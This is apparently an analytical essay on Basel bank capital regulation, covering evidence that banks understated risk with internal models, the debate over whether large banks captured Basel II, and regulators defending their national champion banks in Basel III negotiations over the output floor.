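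They therefore used the shape of the formula for a sharper test. If banks were understating PDs to save capital, they should have done so most for safe borrowers, because a small reduction in PD saves the most capital there. For companies with below-median PDs, banks did underestimate defaults by about one percentage point more in approved portfolios than in the others, while for companies with above-median PDs there was no statistically significant difference. Greater market power or a generally worse model would not easily produce this pattern.

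The mismatch between risk weights and losses was larger under the advanced version, which gave banks more freedom. This counts against another possible explanation, that supervisors made banks stick to approved models that had gone out of date. Banks may also have been overcautious with loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, to impress their supervisors, as their PDs for those loans slightly exceeded actual defaults in most years. That could explain part of the gap between the two groups, but not why PDs in the approved portfolios were lower than the default rates that followed.

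The loss figures are weaker evidence against the models. Banks lost about 0.5% on both groups of loans, and only slightly more in the approved portfolios in most years, so the lower risk weights did not reflect lower losses. The figures also do not show that the banks had too little capital overall, because the flat weight of the standardised approach might have been too high. Behn and colleagues do not say whether the models left society better or worse off.

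The published article, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), reaches the same main conclusion, that banks systematically underreported risk. It adds that they did so more where they had more to gain.

### Weak banks and their models

Mariathasan and Merrouche found something similar beyond German company loans, in a study of whole banks. They followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010 and measured each bank's risk-weighted assets as a share of its total assets. All of the banks eventually received approval for internal models, so the comparison is between banks before and after approval.

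After approval, this share fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, that raised the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital. By comparison, much of the debate over the next accord, Basel III, was about changing the requirement by around two points. Vallascas and Hagendorff (2013), as summarised by Mariathasan and Merrouche, estimated an effect of about the same size. They also found that movements in risk-weighted assets did not follow market measures of the banks' risk.

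The fall in average risk weights persisted when Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loans that banks held, so changes in lending do not seem to fully explain it. The fall was largest at banks with little capital, which had the strongest incentive to understate risk, and in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers or each had to watch many banks with models. Better risk measurement would not obviously lower risk weights most at banks with little capital, and those banks' models did not seem to be worse than other banks'.

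Among the banks that failed during the crisis, those without internal models reported rising risk before they collapsed, while those with models reported no increase. Those with models that were also short of capital reported falling risk. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that strategic modelling explains part of the fall in reported risk, so the rest may have honest causes.

### Which banks gained

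Internal models were expensive to build and get approved, so in Germany only the largest banks used them. Behn and colleagues found that these banks increased their company lending by about 9% relative to other banks after the reform. The increase went mainly to borrowers with low probabilities of default, where the capital savings were largest. Small banks' capital requirements stayed roughly the same, but they now competed with large banks that needed less capital for the same loan. The effect resembles raising rivals' costs, although the large banks gained their advantage by lowering their own costs.

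These results concern what banks did with the rule after it was adopted. Banks would have had the same reasons to understate risk if the committee had chosen internal models entirely on its own judgement, so the results cannot show whether lobbying by the large banks put the models into the accord.

Newer work has not strengthened the case for models. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the field, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) recommend simpler rules combined with high requirements for shareholders' capital. Since Basel II, the Basel Committee has limited how far models can reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets, but its *IRB approach*, the rulebook chapter that contains the formulas, still derives a bank's risk weights from the bank's own estimates.

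## Whether the large banks captured Basel II

In November 1997 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large American and European banks, began pressing supervisors to base capital requirements on banks' own measurements of risk. Basel II adopted this approach in 2004. Lall argues that the IIF and similar associations captured the accord. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the same negotiations using archives and interviews and concluded that the banks had unprecedented access but that it often failed to give them influence.

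According to Lall, large banks learned of the committee's plans before anyone else, through personal contacts, and so helped to shape the early drafts. Supervisors and banks then spent years working on those drafts. Starting again became harder each year, and groups that arrived later could change only details. Lall calls this first-mover advantage. He expects it to matter only where negotiators need no real approval at home, since a parliament that can reject the final text can also undo early gains. He thinks capital rules are too technical for legislators to scrutinise properly.

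### The IIF's contacts

Lall gives detailed evidence of the banks' access to the Basel Committee. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the Committee from 1977 to 1988, helped found the IIF. In March 1995 a later chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to hold confidential talks between banks and supervisors. William McDonough of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who was chairman for most of the Basel II negotiations, was a friend of Dallara's and had worked for 22 years at a Chicago bank.

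The IIF also created a steering committee to advise on the new accord. Lall's article says it did so before negotiations began. Lall's earlier paper, *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (2009), dates the committee to June 1999, the month of the first consultation paper. Both dates are well before 2001, when most of the small banks noticed the proposals.

Interviews in *Banking on the public*, a doctoral thesis by Blom (2011), support this part of the argument. An IIF representative described meetings at the highest level and said that the committee's secretariat had asked the private sector for help developing proposals. The public consultations were lopsided too. Financial firms and their associations sent 70% of the 257 responses to the second paper, and other private companies sent 3%. In 2003, one of the few outsiders, a community group from the Bronx, warned the committee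 about subprime mortgages.

Lall's claim that contacts mattered more than wealth is less certain. He points out that the five most influential American banks held only 36% of the country's deposits. But that is a large share for five banks, and rich banks find it easier to build relationships with central bankers.

### The market-risk rules of 1993–96

The banks had already won a similar argument about market risk, the risk of losing money when the prices of securities move. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks would need against this risk. The IIF objected that the proposal left out the most advanced models already in use, value-at-risk (VaR) models, which estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one trading day in a hundred. The committee proposed allowing them in April 1995 and adopted the final rule in 1996, even though its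 own tests had shown that different banks' models produced quite different capital requirements for the same portfolio.

The IIF's written objections of 1993 and support for VaR models from the Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers, are more likely to have influenced this reversal than the confidential talks that Padoa-Schioppa and Dallara arranged. Lall's article connects the reversal with those talks, but the two men met in March 1995, only a month before the committee published its new position, and the committee had been investigating VaR models throughout 1994, according to Lall's earlier paper. The banks did not get everything they wanted, because the committee set strict conditions for using the models and multiplied their results by at least three.

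This episode made it easier to argue that banks should model credit risk as well. It should also have been a warning about the models. After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that its losses on five days in a single quarter had exceeded a level that its model predicted would be exceeded on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has little more than sixty trading days, so the model had predicted fewer than one such day. According to Lall, nobody on the committee questioned the models when it drafted Basel II the following year.

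### What the banks asked for and what they got

Lall compares the committee's original proposals with the associations' requests and the final rules. Besides the IIF, the main associations were the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represented more than 860 institutions, and the European Securitisation Forum (ESF). In a securitisation, a bank pools loans and sells claims on them in slices, called tranches, some of which take losses before others.

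| Subject | Committee's proposal | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Use rating agencies' ratings | IIF: recognise large banks' internal credit-risk models | Large banks may use internal ratings |
| Credit derivatives | Add a capital charge, the "w factor" | ISDA: drop it | Dropped in September 2001 |
| Market risk | Use a standard formula | IIF: use VaR models | VaR models accepted in 1996 |
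| Securitisation | Tie risk weights to agencies' ratings | ESF and IIF: lower the weights for rated tranches | Lower weights for rated tranches |

For banks on the internal-ratings approach, the final accord cut the risk weight on securitisation tranches rated AAA, the top rating, from 20% in the 1999 draft to 7%. A bank holding 100 million of these tranches therefore needed 0.56 million of capital instead of 1.6 million. For the same banks, the weight on tranches rated A fell from 50% to 12%. Banks on the standardised approach kept the 1999 weights. The ESF had called the higher weights excessive and described securitised assets as safe, and the committee lowered the weights in several steps after consulting the industry.

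Lall's best evidence of influence concerns credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. ISDA argued that the w factor, a capital charge on these contracts, was unjustified because losses on them had been minimal. Some committee members had worried that derivatives could concentrate risk, but the committee still dropped the charge. A former member later told Lall that they had gone too far after the industry convinced them that such instruments needed less capital, and added that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

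The table as a whole is weaker evidence of capture, because it covers four subjects on which the banks lobbied successfully and leaves out those on which they did badly. One of the four decisions, on market risk, came before the Basel II negotiations started.

Lall also argues that the accord failed by the committee's own standards. In 1999 the committee said the new rules should at least maintain the overall level of capital, promote competitive equality and cover more kinds of risk. Critics can use these aims as the definition of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for. By January 2001 the committee was promising to maintain capital only for banks on the standardised approach, and would let banks with advanced models reduce theirs by up to 10% in the first two years.

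However, Lall overstates the harm to competitive equality. He compares a fall in required capital of up to 26.7% for banks using advanced models with a rise of 1.7% for banks on the standardised approach. In the committee's fifth impact study, the fall was for smaller banks and the rise was for large ones, so the figures cannot show that large banks gained at small banks' expense. Comparisons of the same banks under different methods did find lower requirements under the models, but the difference was smaller.

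### The models that the committee refused

The banks wanted more than internal ratings. In 1998 the IIF proposed letting banks use their own models to calculate the capital needed for credit risk. A full model estimates how much a bank could lose on all its loans together, taking into account how likely the borrowers are to default at the same time. Under the approach the committee adopted, banks estimate only the risk of each loan, and the committee's formula accounts for simultaneous defaults and calculates the capital.

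A task force of supervisors had been studying such models since 1994. It surveyed 20 large banks in ten countries and heard private presentations from banks and software vendors, according to the Basel Committee's *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999). The task force concluded that the models might improve how banks managed risk but were not ready to be used to set capital requirements. There was too little data on defaults, and supervisors had no good way of checking the results.

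Banks and their associations sent nine of the 22 responses. Some objected that the committee wanted the kind of test it used for market risk, where a supervisor can compare a model's predictions with hundreds of days of trading. Others said that different banks' results could not, and should not, be uniform. The committee still said in *Summary of Responses Received on the Report "Credit Risk Modelling"* (2000) that it was not actively considering capital rules based on full models, and that any future rules of that kind would need a robust validation process.

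So the IIF was partly defeated on credit risk, though the table records a victory. It had asked the committee to recognise banks' models, and the committee recognised only some of the inputs. The committee still conceded a lot. The same document said that the industry was helping to develop the internal-ratings approach, which the committee expected to prepare the way for full models later. The models the committee refused would also have let banks control the correlations between borrowers' defaults, which supervisors could hardly have checked.

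### Where lobbying failed

Young's article finds that private influence on Basel II sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compares campaigns aimed at the Basel Committee with campaigns in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It combines process tracing with statistical methods, including one that looks for combinations of conditions under which campaigns succeed. It found that several conditions were necessary for influence but none was enough by itself, and that the combination that produced it was fragile. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded.

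An early dispute over mortgages shows that banks that wanted looser rules for themselves had good reason to want stricter ones for their competitors. Germany gave low risk weights to commercial mortgages and to the bonds of its specialised mortgage banks. Banks elsewhere feared that this would help their German competitors in the international mortgage market. The American, British and Italian supervisors opposed the low weights, while the French and Spanish supported Germany. The argument delayed the first consultation paper by several months, and the committee eventually allowed national exceptions.

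Banks were more united against a new capital charge for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, failed systems and earthquakes. Supervisors were thinking of Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after one trader lost about 827 million pounds. Banks replied that they already managed such risks in the ordinary course of business, but the committee kept the charge. One insider, speaking second-hand, told Blom that the charge was partly a concession to European supervisors, who worried that internal ratings would leave banks with too little capital.

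The charge was substantial at first. Blom, drawing on a 2008 book by the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo, reports an impact study of the January 2001 proposals. For large banks on the simpler version of the internal-ratings approach, the study predicted that requirements would rise by 14% for credit risk alone and by 24% with operational risk included. Even on the advanced version, their total requirement would have risen by 5%. A bank that expected a 24% increase had not yet won very much, although Lall treats the large banks as having already prevailed by this stage because the draft included internal ratings.

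The committee spent the next three years adjusting the formulas, in constant discussion with the industry. Blom thinks it also gave way on operational risk, leaving a low charge that banks with advanced methods could easily avoid. Although the banks had failed to prevent the charge, they won much of the argument over its size. When the committee published the final accord, the IIF and ISDA still complained that it gave national regulators too much discretion, according to the news report *Bank associations hit out Basel II failings*. The IIF also disliked the committee's plan to introduce the approaches at different times.

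Goldbach, a political scientist, tried in 2015 to count successes and failures for nine groups of participants. He counted a proposal as a success if the group supported it and it appeared in the accord, and as a failure if the group supported it and it did not appear. Opposing something that the committee adopted also counted as a failure. One of his tallies gives the three most active participants:

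| Participant | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The success rates, calculated here from the counts, suggest that large banks did not control the negotiations. But like other tallies of requests, they do not measure how much the banks won. Goldbach finds that two kinds of alliance shaped the accord at the same time: alliances between national politicians and firms from their own country, and alliances between international banks and regulators who wanted common rules. He does not conclude that the banks were weak.

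### Latecomers who won and latecomers who lost

According to Lall, small banks and developing countries arrived too late to stop internal ratings. A vice-president of an American community-bank association told him that the approach was "already set in stone" by the time they got involved. America's Community Bankers, another association, wrote in 2001 that small banks could not afford the systems they needed to qualify for lower capital requirements. The central banks of India and China complained that the rules suited large banks in rich countries. When five large developing countries raised the issue at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process.

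Small banks could have complained earlier, since the first consultation paper, published in June 1999, mentioned internal ratings. But it covered the idea in only a few paragraphs, and a small bank would have had trouble guessing how the idea would develop.

German companies did much better, although they were late as well. Few small or medium-sized firms in Germany had a rating from an agency, and many people feared that the accord would make loans to these firms more expensive. In the autumn of 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, with an election approaching, threatened to veto any European law based on Basel II that had this effect. The committee had already agreed to lower the requirements by the time business associations for these firms first wrote to it, during its third consultation in 2003. On average, banks would need about 10% less capital for loans to companies with annual sales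 below 50 million euros than for loans to large ones.

This is a serious problem for Lall's theory. The accord needed European legislation, so a government could threaten to block it at home, and the threat worked. Goldbach allows for such cases, arguing that late arrivals can succeed if they raise the alarm in their own country and the committee needs every member's agreement. Developing countries had no vote on the committee, so they could not make such a threat. American community banks had a government on the committee, but its central bank was leading the project.

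The accord also drew scrutiny in the US Congress, where Tarullo (2006) told a Senate committee that the advanced approach was unreliable, would sharply reduce banks' capital and might be too opaque to supervise. American regulators delayed the rules and planned to require them for only about twenty of the largest banks. Domestic opponents could therefore limit what the banks involved early on had won, though they did not remove internal ratings from the accord.

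### Why developing countries did badly

Developing countries lost for reasons that may have had little to do with lobbying by banks. In *The Political Economy of Basle II and Implications for Emerging Economies*, Griffith-Jones and Persaud (2003) argue that Basel II did almost the opposite of what regulation should do to correct failures in banking. In their view, large banks need the strictest rules because they endanger the whole financial system, and good lending depends on local knowledge. Banks also tend to follow one another into booms and out again, so regulators should avoid measures of risk that rise and fall with the market. Griffith-Jones and Persaud conclude that Basel II bears the hallmarks of capture, although nobody may ever know whether it was captured.

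Their method has the same weakness as Stigler's. They infer influence from who gained, but supervisors can also write bad rules because they sincerely hold mistaken ideas.

Griffith-Jones and Persaud are more convincing when they criticise the committee for not setting lower capital requirements for lending spread across rich and poor countries. Economies in the two groups often have their bad years at different times, so a bank that lends to both is less likely to suffer all its losses at once. Using ten years of loan data, they simulated unexpected losses and found them almost 23% higher for a portfolio of only rich-country borrowers than for one that also included borrowers from poor countries. The committee had accepted a similar argument for small companies on weaker evidence. Griffith-Jones and Persaud attribute this difference in treatment to Germany's seat on the committee.

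The committee's membership explains this omission better than capture by large international banks does. At the time, all 13 member countries were rich, and a group of 13 outside countries, including China and Russia, could only comment on the committee's work. Capture is a poor explanation because the large international banks did much of the lending to developing countries, so a discount would have reduced their own capital requirements.

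### American power and shared assumptions

Other scholars put less weight on the IIF. Duncan Wood, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that the committee's decisions depended most on the United States' ability to obtain agreements that suited it and its banks. Lall replies that Congress criticised American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage. But the United States could have disadvantaged its regional banks and still served its largest ones. Haselmann and colleagues have since found that regulators were more likely to oppose a proposal when their country's largest bank opposed it.

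American officials had a leading role. The New York Federal Reserve was an early advocate of models, and Herring (2007) credits researchers in the Federal Reserve System with significant contributions to developing and calibrating them. But Institutional Investor's *Basel under threat* describes sharp differences between the two main American bank supervisors, so it is hard to identify a single American interest.

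Tarullo's 2008 book, as Blom summarises it, describes a process that resembled groupthink. The Federal Reserve and the banks set the direction, and the committee's members became absorbed in designing an ideal system without knowing what problems they would meet, and stopped discussing other options. Swiss supervisors apparently did not believe that models belonged in regulation at all, but in the committee they argued mainly for more capital and did not press that point. Lall puts Tarullo among scholars who explain the accord by the need to satisfy domestic interest groups, and rejects that explanation because most of those groups lost. His objection does not apply to the groupthink account, which fits the evidence on internal ratings fairly well.

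### What the committee would have done without the lobbying

Supervisors had their own reasons to replace Basel I. They already knew, without the IIF telling them, that its flat 100% weight for company loans was crude. By March 1998, the ten largest American banks had securitised non-mortgage loans equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. A Federal Reserve researcher warned that large banks would increasingly exploit the gap between the rules and the banks' real risks unless regulators measured risk more accurately.

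But they did not have to conclude that banks should supply the measurements. In February 1998 the committee's chairman, Tom de Swaan, still saw "formidable obstacles" to using credit-risk models for regulation. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve also found problems with banks' internal ratings that year. McDonough became chairman in June, and in July the committee decided to renegotiate the accord. By mid-2000, after further lobbying by the IIF, every member supported internal ratings.

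The committee would probably have adopted some form of internal ratings anyway, because the Federal Reserve wanted them, McDonough chaired the committee and the alternatives had obvious flaws. Without the banks' help, it might have taken longer or limited the method to fewer banks. Lobbying seems more likely to have changed the decisions on the w factor and securitisation, where the committee published a stricter rule and then retreated after the industry objected. These decisions come closest to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Even these cases are uncertain, because ISDA was right that losses on credit derivatives had been small so far, and the members who believed it may simply have made a bad judgement.

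### How much Basel II contributed to the financial crisis

Lall's 2009 paper calls Basel II an underlying cause of the crisis. The committee's chairman at the time, Nout Wellink, claimed that the world would have been different if countries had already implemented it. Both claims are hard to establish because the accord was barely in force when the crisis began in the summer of 2007. Europe had just started to apply it, and American banks still used Basel I.

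Lall answers that banks adapted before they had to. A senior investment banker told him that his firm had studied the accord's implications from the day it was published in 2004. Citibank's income from securitising mortgages rose from 71 billion dollars in 2003 to 147 billion within three years of the accord's release, and the bank later wrote off 42 billion dollars of assets related to subprime mortgages. But interest rates were low, house prices were rising, and Basel I already rewarded banks for moving loans off their balance sheets. Citibank could not use the new risk weights until American regulators adopted them, so it would have been taking these risks years before it saved any capital.

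Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, is a better example because it did use the new rules. When it adopted the advanced approach in June 2007, its risk-weighted assets almost halved. The next month it raised its dividend, and its chief executive explained that Basel II had left it with surplus capital. When it collapsed that September, its capital was only about 2% of its total assets. The accord encouraged the bank to pay out money it was about to need. It did not cause the bank's earlier years of rapid expansion, or its dependence on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which dried up in August.

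The 1996 market-risk rules are more closely connected to the crisis. They had been in force for about a decade, and banks had used VaR models to set the capital for trading portfolios that later lost a great deal of money.

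## Regulators who side with their own largest banks

If the Basel Committee acts only when its members agree, a bank may need only its home regulator's support to stop a proposal or win a concession. German mortgage lenders had such support during the Basel II negotiations. Research on Basel II and Basel III suggests that regulators often defend their national champion, the country's largest bank, in this way.

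If each of the committee's 28 jurisdictions had only a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 76%. A single objection can block a proposal under unanimity but not under majority voting. In practice the committee would probably not drop a proposal because a small member disliked it, but a few countries with very large banks can block one. Existing rules also stay in force while members disagree, so unanimity helps banks that want to prevent a stricter rule much more than banks that want a looser one.

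The Basel Committee expects its members to promote global financial stability and not solely national interests, but some former members openly judge it by how well it serves their own country. When officials in Donald Trump's second administration questioned the Basel process, Randal Quarles, formerly the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, defended it by saying it had been "essentially driven by the US interest", according to the news report *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators*. Davies (2025) argues in *The Basel consensus is cracking* that the committee's public show of unity hides divisions among regulators.

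### Thirty proposals and 172 positions

Haselmann and colleagues studied 30 proposals, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. For each one, they recorded the positions of regulators and banks in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and, for Basel III, the European Union. This gave them 172 pairs of positions.

The banks' views were public. Large banks usually answer the committee's consultations under their own names, while small banks reply through associations. The researchers scored each reply from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). They found no large bank that supported any proposal, so they were comparing champions that objected with champions that were indifferent or did not reply.

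Regulators' views were much harder to find. The Federal Reserve received two freedom-of-information requests about the committee between 2019 and 2024 and withheld the material it found as confidential, according to a later GAO audit. Haselmann and colleagues relied mainly on Risk.net, a financial news site that had reported what individual regulators wanted, probably because somebody in the negotiations leaked it. They added speeches, newspaper articles and German parliamentary papers, and they call the result voting records, although they say the committee has never held a vote.

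Some regulators object more often than others, and some proposals attract objections everywhere. The statistical model accounts for both by using country and issue fixed effects. It therefore tests whether a regulator was more likely to object to a proposal that its country's champion bank disliked, given how often that regulator usually objects and how often other regulators objected to the same proposal.

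Each step on the scale towards opposition by the champion raised the probability that its regulator objected by about 30 percentage points. The effect was 45 points for the eight proposals that divided the champions, with at least one strongly opposed and another indifferent. For the other 22 it was 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The raw counts show the same pattern:

| Position of the country's champion | Regulator objected | No recorded objection |
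|---|---|---|
| Opposed a proposal that hurt it more than foreign champions | 28 | 8 |
| Opposed a proposal that champions disliked about equally | 8 | 75 |
| Did not oppose the proposal | 0 | 53 |

Regulators objected to a proposal only when their country's largest bank also opposed it, and they did so in 36 of the 119 cases where the bank opposed one. They objected in 78% of the cases where the bank stood to lose ground to foreign competitors, and in 10% of the others.

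Small banks seem to have had no such support. Their views often matched the champion's, and after accounting for this overlap, the researchers found that small banks had no measurable effect on regulators. Small German and French banks wanted tighter limits on internal models because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage, but European regulators fought to keep the models.

### How much the leaks can show

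Haselmann and colleagues recorded a regulator as in favour or indifferent when they found no evidence that it had objected. Some of the 83 apparent refusals to help a champion may therefore be objections that nobody leaked. If unleaked objections were random, the true link between regulators and champions is probably stronger than the estimate. But the estimate is too high if journalists writing for bankers mostly noticed objections that large banks shared. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

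The sample is also small, and nearly all of the effect comes from eight proposals. The study leaves out Switzerland, Canada and the Nordic countries, which already had stricter rules at home and whose regulators may have behaved differently.

The economist Michael Koetter, who discussed an earlier version of the study at a workshop, asked in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (2021) which banks counted as champions, and whether the French bank BNP Paribas represented both France and the European Union. The 2022 version defines a champion as the largest bank by assets. It lists the EU's champion as indifferent to the new rules on banks' trading portfolios, and the German, French and British champions as strongly opposed. Britain was still in the EU at the time, so even with this definition it is difficult to see which bank the EU's champion could have been.

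Koetter also pointed out that regulators talk to one another and to their banks before the committee publishes a draft. Haselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists who write a draft know it cannot pass if it seriously harms a leading member. A regulator could protect its largest banks at that stage without having to object, and the study would not detect this.

### Dombret and the output floor

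Andreas Dombret, the Bundesbank board member responsible for bank supervision, publicly reversed his position on the output floor for banks' internal models. In October 2015 he called such floors "a reasonable approach" that limited the complexity of the rules, according to Haselmann and colleagues. On 15 November 2016, two weeks before an important committee meeting in Santiago de Chile, he said in *"The new normal" in banking* (Dombret, 2016) that Germany wanted no output floor.

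Without mentioning Germany's largest bank, Dombret said that early impact studies pointed to a significant rise in overall capital requirements, which the committee's governors had promised to avoid. He argued that a floor would also weaken the link between capital and risk, and that the leverage ratio already protected against the misuse of models. He also wanted the committee to change the foundation version of the internal-models approach by lowering the assumed loss on a default from 45% to 40% and abolishing the 1.06 multiplier left over from Basel II. Together these changes would have reduced the capital required for an ordinary unsecured company loan by about 16%.

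The banks wanted much the same. On 28 November 2016, the French banking federation and the association of Germany's private banks issued a joint protest (FBF, 2016). They complained that the committee was ignoring the consequences for Europe and called for risk-sensitive internal models to be preserved. Their agreement with Dombret does not show who had persuaded whom.

Some of Dombret's demands are hard to explain as favours to a champion. He supported abolishing internal models for operational risk, although Haselmann and colleagues list Germany's champion as strongly opposed to the standard method that was to replace them. He also wanted to spare small and medium-sized banks from the new rules, according to the Bundesbank's *Dombret outlines demands ahead of Basel negotiations*. He had a reasonable case on property loans, too. German banks must value property more cautiously than banks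 in many other countries, and Dombret said this had kept their losses very low, but the committee planned to treat all valuation methods alike. If his figures were right, lower requirements for these loans would have reflected lower risk, and savings banks would have benefited as well as the champion.

Dombret's change of mind on the floor could also have been honest, since he had seen the impact studies by then. His argument about the leverage ratio is less convincing. *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), a set of conference slides that reports the same main results as the paper, quotes another speech in which he warned that a leverage ratio would encourage banks to buy high-risk assets. A regulator can accept a low leverage ratio as a safety net and still worry about the incentives it creates, but Dombret seems to have stressed whichever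 point suited his argument at the time.

Dombret said in *Basel III* that by March 2017 the committee had compromised on several other points but not on the floor. The Bundesbank later asked only that any floor should not be too high. In November 2017, a month before the committee adopted a floor, Dombret said in *Look ahead* that tough negotiating had halved the planned capital increase for German banks. He may have overstated the reduction, since negotiators like to impress people at home. Even so, regulators rarely say publicly how much their own country's resistance changed a Basel standard.

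### Speeches and the revolving door

To see whether other regulators changed their minds, Haselmann and colleagues analysed about 1,500 speeches from 2009 to 2016. They used software to pick out the sentences about regulation and count their positive and negative words. In the six months after the committee published a proposal that a champion opposed, regulators from the champion's country became about 6 percentage points less likely to speak favourably of regulation. The drop was about 9 points for proposals that divided the champions. Their tone on other subjects did not change, so general gloom about the economy does not explain the result.

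Counting words is a crude way to detect an opinion. For example, one sentence the study lists as negative is a regulator's assurance that officials are checking a liquidity rule for harmful side effects. The paper's appendix of examples also credits Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve with a passage that the slides attribute to the British regulator Andrew Bailey, but this mistake probably did not affect the results.

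The researchers also used the speeches to test the effect of the revolving door, the movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate. They compared speakers who had spent more than five years at a large bank with the rest. When champions disagreed, a typical change in the champion's position altered the probability of a favourable speech by 3.9 percentage points for the former bankers and 1.6 points for the others, though the 1.6 could easily be chance. The difference was larger for people with more than ten years in banking.

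This is the study's most direct evidence of capture, but it concerns what regulators said in public, not what they did in the committee. Former bankers may see a proposal's flaws sooner because they know the business, or they may have absorbed the industry's way of thinking without being lobbied. The test also leaves out officials who had never worked for a bank but hoped to. The paper's anecdotes about three former Goldman Sachs employees add little, because all three were on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates and not capital requirements.

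### Duty or capture

A regulator who protects the largest bank may be doing the job, since national law makes regulators responsible for their own country's banks and the failure of the largest would usually do the most damage. Haselmann and colleagues reasoned that, if this were the motive, regulators would follow their largest bank less closely in countries where small banks have more of the market. They found no such difference and concluded that capture was the more likely explanation.

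The paper's test is weak, because it compares only six jurisdictions and a single giant bank can endanger a financial system even if hundreds of small banks together are bigger. The paper concedes that it cannot clearly separate the explanations. A better objection to the duty argument is that more capital makes a champion safer. A bank that is far short of a new requirement may have to cut its lending or sell shares at a bad moment, but that justifies giving it more time rather than permanently lowering the requirement.

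Another explanation is that a regulator and its champion may see similar information and independently reach the same conclusion, as the economist Takeo Hoshi suggests in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"* (2023). He proposes testing this with a survey that gives regulators identical information from different sources.

Shared information could explain many of the 36 objections, especially where a proposal suited most countries but was wrong for one of them, as Dombret claimed about German mortgages. It does not easily explain why regulators objected so rarely when a proposal hurt every champion, since a rule that is bad for every country gives them just as much reason to object. Overall, the pattern looks more like regulators defending their banks against foreign competition. This does not establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the study does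 not show that the banks' actions caused the regulators to take their side.

### What became of the disputed proposals

Haselmann and colleagues judged that the committee delayed, weakened or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. These included all eight that had divided the champions, but only three of the other 22. American and British regulators mostly resisted rules that would hurt investment banks, while European regulators resisted higher capital requirements.

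Some of the classifications are wrong or doubtful. The study counts the output floor and the new standard method for operational risk as not implemented, but the committee adopted both in December 2017. It also counts the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly in a crisis, as almost unchanged, although the committee relaxed it in January 2013. If the first two count as undiluted and the third as diluted, six of the eight divisive proposals were diluted, compared with four of the other 22. The gap is still wide, but it rests on very few cases.

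Germany's resistance did not clearly weaken the floor. In late 2016, according to the Bundesbank, the committee was considering a limit of either 20% or 40% on how much models could reduce a bank's requirement. The final limit was 27.5%.

Hoshi questions whether dilution was bad. A floor limits the damage from faulty or manipulated models, but standard risk weights tempt banks to choose the riskiest loans within each category. People can reasonably disagree about which danger is greater, and some of the changes may have improved the rules. Hoshi adds that banks' business models differ between countries, and that unanimity may protect those countries from a uniform rule that would make them all vulnerable to the same shock.

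This is a fair defence of letting countries object, but it assumes they object for good reasons. When a large international bank fails, people abroad bear some of the losses, and its home regulator has little incentive to consider them. Haselmann and colleagues also worry that countries outside the negotiations may adopt rules designed to suit other countries' largest banks. Koetter replies that the study has no data on what those countries want.

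### When European banks succeeded together

*When Does Finance Win?* (Commain 2022), a doctoral thesis, followed 29 parts of Basel III from the committee's first proposals to the final international and European rules. Commain used software to work out from consultation letters what each interest group wanted. He treated lobbying success as influence only where the lobbying had caused it. Like Young, he looked for combinations of conditions that led to success.

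Commain found that when European financial groups acted together strongly, they succeeded if circumstances outside their control also helped, and otherwise failed. This can be consistent with the finding by Haselmann and colleagues that regulators seldom objected when champions everywhere disliked a proposal, because European banks can agree among themselves and still disagree with American ones. Over the output floor, for example, the British, German and French champions were all strongly opposed, while the American one was indifferent. Commain also included the stage at which the European Union turned the standards into law, when European banks no longer had to overcome resistance from American regulators.

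## Weakening an agreed rule when countries adopt it: Basel III

A Basel standard doesn't bind a bank until the bank's country adopts it, so banks that lose an argument in Basel can try again at home. They have had plenty of time to do this with the last part of Basel III, which the committee agreed in December 2017. Nine years later, the European Union applies most of it, Britain plans to start in January 2027, and the United States still has no final rules.

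### The floor and how the committee settled it

European banks most wanted to soften the output floor, which stops a bank from using its own models to set risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure in the regulator's table. If the table gives 100, a bank whose models give 50 must count 72.5, while a bank whose models give 80 is unaffected. The floor limits the damage when models understate risk, as they seem to have done in Germany.

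Banks objected that the floor would hurt safe lenders most. The table gives most companies without a credit rating the same weight, and few European companies have a rating. European banks also keep most of the mortgages they make, while American banks sell many of theirs to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A European bank could therefore have low modelled weights because many of its loans were safe, and still need more capital.

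Large American banks had less to lose from the Basel floor. Since 2010 a law known as the Collins Amendment has forbidden them to hold less capital than the standardised rules require, so they already faced something like a floor of 100%. This probably explains why the largest American bank was indifferent to the Basel floor while its European rivals fought it.

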